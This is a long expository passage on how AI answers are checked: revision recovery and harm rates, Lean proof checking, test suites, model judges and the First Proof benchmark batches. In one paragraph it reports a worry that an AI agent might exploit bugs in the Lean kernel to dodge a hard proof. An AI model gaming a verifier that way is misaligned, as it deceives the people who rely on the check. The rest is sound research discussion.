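A revision can replace a wrong answer with a right one, which a filter cannot do, but it can also spoil a right answer. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

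Zhang (2026) studied 29 models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, first answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark correctly, or 89.3%. It then reconsidered each answer without any new information. It corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. The net loss was 37 correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell even though the recovery rate was more than six times the harm rate, because the model started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one.

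Gains and losses cancel when initial accuracy equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the recovery and harm rates, which is about 86.5% here. A model with the same rates would have gained accuracy if it had started below this level. Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but a much higher harm rate of 19.1%. It still gained 25.5 percentage points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right.

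Revision is therefore harder to justify for a model that is already accurate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that for revision to raise accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than three times the harm rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 5.3% causes a net loss even if revision corrects every error. Llama-3.1-70B's harm rate on BoolQ was just over that limit.

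Both rates depend on what the model sees when it revises. Reitich gave two models the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. That is only 1.4 points above Llama's original score, so using Llama alone would have achieved most of the gain.

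Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that repeated revision moves accuracy towards the break-even level, wherever it starts, if the recovery and harm rates stay constant. Their predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of revision in tests on eight models and eight datasets. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) concludes that most answers will eventually be right if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate. Llama-3.1-70B easily meets that condition on BoolQ, but at constant rates its accuracy would settle at about 86.5%, below the 89.3% it had before any revision.

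## Verification by proof checkers, tests and fixed rules

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so a system that uses one can retry any number of times, and the extra attempts will add only correct answers. No language model can guarantee this. An ordinary program can, but only for errors that someone has been able to write as rules. Such programs range from proof checkers, which examine every step of an argument, to one-line rules that reject an empty answer, and none of them relies on a model's judgement.

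### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could check a proof this way by hand, but there are so many steps that they use software. The four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem both have formal proofs.

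Lean is the most popular software of this kind among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. It is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains results that Lean has already checked, and new proofs can build on them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Mathlib contains more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions.

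Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem about as small as a theorem can be. With its proof filled in, it reads:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement, 2 = 2, comes after the first colon, and the proof comes after `by`. The proof here is a single command, `rfl`, which applies the rule that anything equals itself. Lean evaluates both sides, finds that they are the same and accepts the theorem. If the statement were 2 = 3, the same proof would produce an error. Lean checks a research proof in the same way, but with many thousands of steps.

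Abramov's first version has `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts this placeholder for any goal, true or false, so that people can leave gaps while they work. A proof with a gap like this proves nothing, so anyone relying on a Lean proof should check that it contains no `sorry`.

Lean includes many tools that help people and AI systems find proofs, but a small component called the *kernel* has to check every proof before it counts, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs, though. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike of them in 2026, in Lean and in other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has seen no agent try this unless asked to.

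To guard against bugs in a proof checker, people usually export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner built a checker that is itself formally verified. Mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

### A proof that nobody has to read first

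The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, also from November 2026, shows why this guarantee matters. The conjecture is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The *diameter* of a polytope is the fewest edges that connect the two corners farthest apart. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is ever more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides, three dimensions and a diameter of three, which equals this limit. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that exceeded the limit by 5%.

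That left open whether the diameter always stays below some polynomial in the two numbers. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, because its textbook form moves along edges from corner to corner. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026.

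In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that researchers had been divided about the answer and that most would not have bet either way. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, accepted the result within days without looking at the proof: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

Nobody could have tested this result by computing an example, because the polytopes in the construction are too large. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest one has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. Without Lean, specialists would have had to read the whole argument before anyone could rely on it.

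The difference also shows in OpenAI's first large release of mathematics, in October 2026. About 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Three papers, none with Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

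### Retrying with and without a sound verifier

A sound verifier also changes what a system gains from repeated attempts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 checking its own answers with GPT-4 under the control of a program that could not be wrong. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks:

- In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. An algebra program evaluates the result.
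- In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a small network so that no two joined points match. A short loop checks every line.
- In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator follows the moves and checks that each is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones.

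In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct. The loop stopped if it answered yes. Otherwise, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, the program checked the solution, and the feedback was either only that the answer was wrong or also included the first error. The simplest version repeated the original question, without criticism or earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

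| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Program: verdict only | Program: first error | Program: 15 fresh guesses | Program: 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, while every version with the program raised it on all four. Making 25 fresh guesses worked better than detailed feedback on every task except Blocksworld. Extra guesses did not help without a verifier. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy stayed within two points of that of a single answer on every task.

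Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a criticism matters much less than earlier work had claimed. Their Blocksworld result is an exception, since naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. With 100 problems per task, chance could explain most of the differences between the versions with feedback, but not one this large.

GPT-4's main fault as a checker was rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded them and ended on later, worse answers. It accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones, so a colouring it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one it rejected.

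In the Game of 24, the loop scored 3%, and false rejections do not explain why. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and retrying with a filter that accurate should have raised accuracy well above 5%. One possible reason for the low score is that the researchers measured these rates on puzzles of all difficulties but ran the loop on hard ones. Another is that GPT-4's criticisms made later answers worse, because they tended to suggest incorrect solutions, which went into the next prompt.

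The model was GPT-4-0613, from June 2023. Current models are far more capable and usually reason at length before they answer, so these scores are weak evidence of how well these models check themselves. The typical error may also have changed, since the language-model judges that Iyengar tested on mathematics problems mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, nearly the opposite of GPT-4's behaviour on graph colouring. With a sound verifier, a stronger model just needs fewer guesses before one passes.

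### When Lean checks a different statement

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement that somebody has to write, and that statement may differ from the intended one, much as Aletheia's interpretations of the Erdős problems did.

Small details can change the meaning of a formal statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. It is worse if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

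Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems make mistakes of this sort in *Turing Agent*. Their system translated 143 theorem statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science into Lean, once with the model GLM-5.3 and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lean accepted 97.2% of the translations made with GLM-5.3 and 99.3% of those made with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well formed. But only 57.3% and 61.5% also kept the original meaning, so about four in ten of the accepted statements were unfaithful. With the same two models, Claude Code, the strongest other system they tried, produced translations that were both well formed and faithful for 40.6% and 29.4% of the statements.

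Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the translations in this test kept the original meaning. A mechanical test instead tries to prove in Lean that the translation and a trusted reference version imply each other. On theorems this hard, the proof search can run out of time even when the translation is correct. The mechanical test also needs a reference version, which a new theorem does not have. People or models therefore still have to judge whether a formal statement is faithful.

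Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. According to a passage from the Xena post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, 290 OpenAI theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, but readers can easily assume that the code proves the main theorems.

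The same care applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many, a claim Lean did not check.

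Formal proof leaves people much less to check. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader has to check only the main statement and the definitions it uses. For one release of ten results, that meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog. A person still has to do this checking, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the October release that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

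### Test suites

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so programmers rely on tests. Each test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Afoud and Wu describe how a pipeline could use tests to check a repair. In their example, the reported bug is that timestamps lose their time zone. The project supplies one test that currently fails and must pass after the repair, and a larger set that already passes and must still pass afterward.

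Suppose an agent has to change two files, one that writes timestamps and one that reads them. After each edit, a program checks that the edit applies cleanly, that the file is still valid code and that the tests for that file pass. It then runs all the tests, and three old ones fail because they read timestamps in the previous format. Each edit is correct by itself, but the two do not fit with the rest of the software. The system therefore revises the repair plan and redoes only the edits that depend on the revised part.

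Unlike a proof checker, tests can pass a wrong program, as with the function that cut decimals down to whole numbers. They can also reject correct work. For example, a test may require an error message in exact words that the bug report never mentioned, so a repair that solves the problem fails if it words the message differently. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

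A false rejection does more harm in a retry loop than in a benchmark. A system that has found a good repair discards it and keeps trying until another version passes the test. That version may fit the test's unintended requirements but be worse in other ways.

### Fixed rules for ordinary questions

A question such as who controlled a company in 1990 has no formal statement or test suite to check the answer against. A program can still apply simple rules, such as requiring the answer to appear in a retrieved document. It searches each passage for the answer as a string of characters, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and rejects the answer if it finds no match.

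Checking that an answer appears word for word in the source document takes very little compute and catches names that the model has invented. But it rejects "fourteen" when the document has "14", and it accepts any wrong answer that appears in the text, such as 2019, the release year of *Parasite*, for the birth year of the film's director.

Afoud and Wu tested rules of this kind in a pilot of their design, VReAct. The questions needed four linked facts, which the agent had to find among 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Seven rules examined each answer, for example whether it was empty, whether it was of the right type and, optionally, whether it occurred in the retrieved text. The researchers ran five versions of the agent, 47 runs in all:

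| Version | Runs | Right | No answer | Cut off by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rules, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two versions without checks had a limit of 12 steps in half their attempts, and reached it every time without giving an answer. In the other half they had no limit, and repeated the same action until the company hosting the model refused further requests. The version with rules but no planner answered eight times and declined twice, each time with a recorded reason.

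These results are much weaker evidence than they look. There were only five different questions, and the agent with rules answered each one twice, with settings that made the second run an exact copy of the first. Its eight right answers therefore count as four out of five. If the five questions were a random sample, four right out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and none right would be consistent with a rate as high as 52%. The versions with rules also blocked repeated actions, which may alone have prevented the endless loops.

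A larger limitation is that no version ever gave a wrong answer, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether rules stop confident errors, the question Afoud and Wu set out to study. It does show that a small agent can be made to stop and report that it has failed.

The rules also produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot, and a model judge produced the other. A "correction" here means that the agent changed its answer after a rejection and the system accepted the new answer, whether or not it was right. The rules also had more opportunities to produce corrections, since they issued 24 rejections and the judges issued three. In both cases, about a third of the rejections led to a correction.

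The judge's one success was detecting that the agent had submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer, which all seven rules had missed. The researchers then wrote an eighth rule for this error in three lines of code. They suggest using a model judge while building a system and turning errors it catches repeatedly into rules, which cost nothing to run.

In one pilot question, the agent made an error that satisfied every rule. The task was to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. It then looked for a navigator connected with that region and returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and in the third step it returned James Cook. Both were people, as required, and both names appeared in a retrieved paragraph.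 The third step needed a region but received a person, and nobody had written a rule that could have caught this.

### Questions that no program can check

Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles because a program can check whether a solution is right. They contrast puzzles with tasks such as creative writing, which have no formal definition of a correct answer. Much of what people ask AI systems to do, such as summarising a report fairly or judging whether a contract is risky, also has no such definition.

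For practical use, they propose several partial checkers, each of which tests what it can. A program could confirm that the trains in a travel plan exist, that the connections leave enough time and that the total is within budget, but not that the traveller would enjoy the trip. The software repair also needs a judgement that tests can't make. After a change has passed every test, Afoud and Wu have a language model decide whether it fixes the reported problem or only satisfies the test that came with it.

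## Verification by language models: checking oneself or another

When no program can check an answer, a system can have a language model judge it. The judge may be the model that wrote the answer, a fresh copy of that model, or a different one. Any of these judges can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### How a model judges an answer

The simplest method is to ask for one verdict on the whole answer. Lu and colleagues gave each verifier a problem and a proposed answer, but not the answer key, and told it to reason in writing before ending with "correct" or "incorrect".

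More detailed instructions can make the check more thorough. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) print the instructions for the last check on their agent's proofs. The model has to act as a reviewer for a leading journal and work out how to solve the problem before it evaluates the proposed solution. It then checks the solution line by line for fallacies, unstated assumptions and calculation errors. Finally, it writes a critique and judges the solution correct, wrong or fixable.

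A verifier can also judge each step separately, which shows where an argument fails. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes Ansatz, a system that stores a proof as a collection of small results called facts. Each fact lists the earlier facts it depends on, and a verifier reviews it separately. If a fact later turns out to be faulty, the system can find every fact that depends on it. Those facts need to be checked again, but they may still be true. Accepted steps do not always produce a complete solution. On one probability problem, Ansatz accumulated 4,102 accepted facts but reached only a partial result.

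For ordinary text, a system can split an answer into claims and check each against a source. "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in Daegu in 1969" contains three claims, and a passage may support one but not the others. In Chain-of-Verification, an early method of this kind, a model writes fact-checking questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft. In the basic form, the model answers from memory, so the check adds no outside evidence.

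Newer systems compare claims with documents. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, includes a check that each statement cited from earlier work matches the original. Aletheia searches the web to verify theorems and avoid inventing them, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Such checks can correct an error that the generator and verifier share. But they cover only claims the answer makes, so they cannot detect a missing step or an uncredited source.

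### Whether checking is easier than answering

Using a model as a verifier makes most sense when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as is clearly the case for some problems. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check proposed factors by multiplying them.

For facts, the comparison is between recognising an answer and recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied both using invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences that stated these facts in different words. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a false alternative.

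The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some points in training, they verified facts well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually.

The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but as verifiers they accepted both the new and old answers. The new training text never stated that the old answer was now false, and real updates seldom do. A model could therefore learn that nine allergens must appear on American food labels, and give that number when asked, but still approve an answer of eight.

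Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap between verifying and producing answers in leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither verify nor produce answers about events with little coverage. With more coverage they could verify an answer but not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both, though never fully for lottery numbers.

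These results do not show that a model can catch its own mistakes. The researchers supplied the false alternatives, and Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model's own wrong answer is usually one to which it assigns a high probability, so it is among the hardest to reject.

Checking an answer to a reasoning problem often involves solving the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and logic questions. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying answers too. The relationship was roughly linear for problems of medium difficulty, but not for very easy or very hard ones.

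Verifiers also recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. One reason the researchers examined is that a verifier may try to solve the problem itself, make a mistake and then reject a right answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well verifiers caught wrong answers.

### Checking oneself and checking another model

In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues had 21 check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The nine benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to social science. Self-checking improved accuracy least, and checking across families improved it most. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. Checking was most useful on mathematical and logical tasks, but self-checking gave little benefit on any of the nine benchmarks.

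The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, both trained to reason at length, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can write such phrases without its check finding anything.

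Another possible reason is that strong models leave fewer errors for any filter to remove. But Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers, when used as verifiers, accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. The number of errors alone would not produce that difference.

Part of the difference between checking oneself and checking others may come from the strength of the model that wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors when a strong model wrote the answers. A strong model that checks itself faces a strong model's errors, whereas answers from other families include those of much weaker models. Comparing the two kinds of checking can therefore mix the effect of generator strength with that of shared blind spots. Lu and colleagues found separate evidence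 for shared blind spots, as checks became less useful when the solver's and verifier's solutions were more similar.

Gorbett and colleagues found that adding a second verifier from another family helps only slightly. This does not contradict the result from Lu and colleagues, who varied the relationship between the verifier and the model that wrote the answer. Gorbett and colleagues instead measured how much two verifiers' errors overlap when both judge the same statements.

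A strong model's errors are probably harder to detect than a weak model's because fewer of them are obvious, such as self-contradictions or slips in simple arithmetic, and more of its wrong answers have a coherent argument behind them. Iyengar's figures for HumanEval show the same effect with ordinary software tests.

Weak generators can benefit more from a good verifier. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and the larger model shrank by 75.7%. In some cases with strong generators, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither removed many errors.

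In *SIEVE*, Kim tested self-checking on six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Self-checking did not improve any model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. The losses were statistically clear only among the smaller models, so for the larger ones the test showed no clear benefit or harm. The Gemma models appeared to improve on HumanEval's programming tasks, but chance could explain the gain.

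Kim also used a much stronger outside verifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Given the same instructions each time, it rejected between 0% and 14.4% of right answers, depending on which model had written them, and accepted up to 89.5% of a Gemma model's wrong answers. A filter that accepted 89.5% of wrong answers and every right one would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to only about 82%. The 89.5% figure may be based on few cases, because a model that solves most school problems produces few wrong answers to test. The results still show that a verifier's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

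Checking work in a separate session can make a difference even when the model is the same. In one version of Ansatz, the agents that proposed facts also reviewed them, using the normal verifier's instructions, and rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later examined 206 of the accepted facts and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, and the fresh verifier may have been wrong about some of them, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten. But the audit led the researchers to withdraw one of this version's seven apparent solutions.

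### Aletheia on First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results from mathematicians' own research before the human proofs become public. The organisers released the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of the Aletheia agent, A and B, which used different Gemini models and worked without human help.

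Both versions kept the loop of generator, verifier and reviser that Aletheia had used on the Erdős problems. For First Proof, the team added the final check described above, a separate call to Gemini 3 Deep Think. An agent could also return "No solution found" or run out of time. Mathematicians then assessed what remained:

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
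| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Each agent offered six solutions. Four of A's and five of B's were right, if B's disputed solution to problem 8 counts. That rate, nine out of 12, is far higher than in the Erdős study, where most of the solutions the verifier accepted were wrong. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher rate to improvements in both the models and the agent built around them. The problems also differed, so comparing the two rates does not measure the improvement exactly.

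The team reports that Aletheia solved all six problems it answered, counting a problem as solved if at least one of its two solutions was right. People used their expertise to choose the better solution to each problem. Choosing at random would have given four or five right solutions on average. The system accepted both of its solutions to problem 7 and had no way to identify the wrong one.

Agent A's proof of problem 7 relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. The rule holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. The problem also required about ten times more computing than the team had seen before, partly because solutions needed more rounds with the verifier. Extra rounds give a wrong proof more chances to pass verification, but they can also lead to a correct proof, as they did for agent B.

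The last check did not catch these errors. Of the 13 solutions that reached it, it rejected only agent B's attempt at problem 3. It marked agent A's flawed proof of problem 7 as fixable, and the model revised the proof without removing the fatal error. It accepted agent A's inadequate solution to problem 8 and agent B's solution to problem 5 as correct. Agent B had misread problem 5 by taking a technical term in an outdated sense, an error that a verifier can easily make too.

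Checking the flawed proof step by step is also difficult. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes tests of a checking agent, based on GPT-5.4, on both proofs of problem 7. Without guidance, the agent was likely to object to an assumption that specialists in the area accept, or to a later error that followed from the main one. The researchers therefore removed the second half of the flawed proof and stated the accepted assumption before testing whether the agent could find the main error. A verifier that rejects a wrong proof for the wrong reason is still useful as a filter, but the reviser may then try to fix a step that was correct.

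Experts did not fully agree on what counts as correct either. None of the seven who read agent B's solution to problem 8 identified an error, but they disagreed about whether some vague steps needed more detail than a minor revision would supply. A model's verdict on such a proof depends partly on how much detail its instructions require.

Declining to answer was still clearly better than offering a proof for every problem. In the organisers' own trials, systems including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. Checking the unfiltered output took a lot of work. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models in the first round had together solved perhaps eight problems, but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Some proofs contained a crucial mistake deep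 inside a tedious calculation.

Aletheia offered no solution to problems 4 and 6, but InfoQ (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model solved both, along with three others. Aletheia's verifier may have rejected correct proofs of these two problems, or its generator may never have found any. OpenAI had first counted six solved problems, but its solution to problem 2 turned out to be flawed. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, and for some problems people chose the best of several attempts.

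### Later batches, with and without the option to decline

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited about 30 referees. They required each system to return ten solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times and check their work. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. The referees passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

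The referees repeatedly found proofs that covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs stated that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. A verifier that checks only the written steps may miss such a gap, because every sentence around it can be true.

Citation checks also failed, although the harnesses included them. Several solutions to problem 2 followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, reusing its terminology and even the labels in its argument, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author who submitted such work would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Checking each listed citation cannot find this problem, which would require a separate search for earlier work that resembles the proof.

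The third batch, in October 2026, used negative scores so that systems would have a reason to give no answer when they were likely to be wrong. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, a declined problem scored zero, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. *Continual Graph Memory* gives the results, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models:

| System | Models | Declined | Correct |
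|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |

Only Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined any problems. Three of its five submissions were right. Each problem it declined was solved by at least one other system, but nobody knows what Siege would have submitted. The penalty for wrong answers did not help Humanize, which used an open model and could not recognise its wrong answers. It submitted ten solutions with major errors and would have scored better by submitting nothing.

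ProofCouncil's result fits the evidence for combining model families, but the improvement may not come from that alone, because ProofCouncil also made many more model calls than GPT-6 Astra did alone and cost $1,888, compared with $36. A harness does not guarantee an improvement. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone at its maximum effort setting.

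Citations improved but remained a weakness. First Proof (2026) reports that referees considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. The referees scored correctness and attribution separately because a proof can be correct without crediting the work it relies on.

### Requiring every check to pass

A system can reduce false acceptances by running several checks and rejecting an answer if any of them rejects it. This strict rule also rejects more right answers. In the earlier example, 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and each check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks make independent errors, the results are:

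| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| At least two of three accept | 97 | 194 | 33% |
| All three accept | 73 | 24 | 75% |
| All five accept | 59 | 2 | 96% |

The majority rule accepts more right answers than a single check, while the strict rule gives much higher accuracy. *TCSAlgBench* uses the majority rule. GPT-5.5 judges each proof in three separate calls, and at least two must accept it. This rule suits a benchmark because rejecting a correct proof distorts the score as much as accepting an incorrect one. The strict rule is better when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm and someone else can handle the questions left unanswered.

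*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics, uses a much stricter version of the rule. The model checks each proof 64 times. The system discards any check without a readable score and accepts the proof only if at least 60 checks remain and all of them pass it. DeepSeek used a similar rule with DeepSeekMath-V2.

With so many checks, even rare false rejections add up. If each of 64 independent checks wrongly rejected 1% of correct proofs, only 53% of correct proofs would pass them all. For 90% to pass, each check could wrongly reject only about one correct proof in 600. Step-by-step checking has the same problem if one rejected step means rejecting the whole proof. With 50 steps and a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, only 36% of correct proofs would pass.

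Repeated checks by one model are not independent, however. A clear, correct proof that the model reliably accepts may pass all 64 checks, so the strict rule loses fewer correct proofs than this arithmetic suggests. But repetition catches only errors that the model detects at least occasionally. Catching the rest requires a different kind of check, such as another model, a search of the literature or a proof checker.

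When no proof passes, the Nemotron system takes the 32 highest-ranked proofs, writes four new versions based on each, and checks again, for up to eight rounds. If every proof still fails, it submits the highest-ranked one instead of abstaining. This can't lower its score in an olympiad, where a wrong proof scores no worse than a blank page. Under the scoring of First Proof's third batch, the same policy could lose points on every problem the system failed to solve.

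## Self-critique: finding faults in an answer and revising it

In self-critique, a system tries to improve its answer, which requires more than a verdict on whether to release it. The system has three separate tasks: noticing that something is wrong, locating and stating the fault, and repairing it.

An example in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) shows how noticing an error differs from locating and repairing it. A model had to sort the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity alphabetically. It compared their letters correctly for three steps, but in the fourth it wrote the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa". To notice the error, a critic only has to see that one of the four words is missing. To locate and state it, the critic has to find that the fourth step dropped "hypochlorite". Repairing it means putting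 the word back after "credulity". The model's last line still listed all four words in the right order, despite the error in its reasoning.

### Early methods

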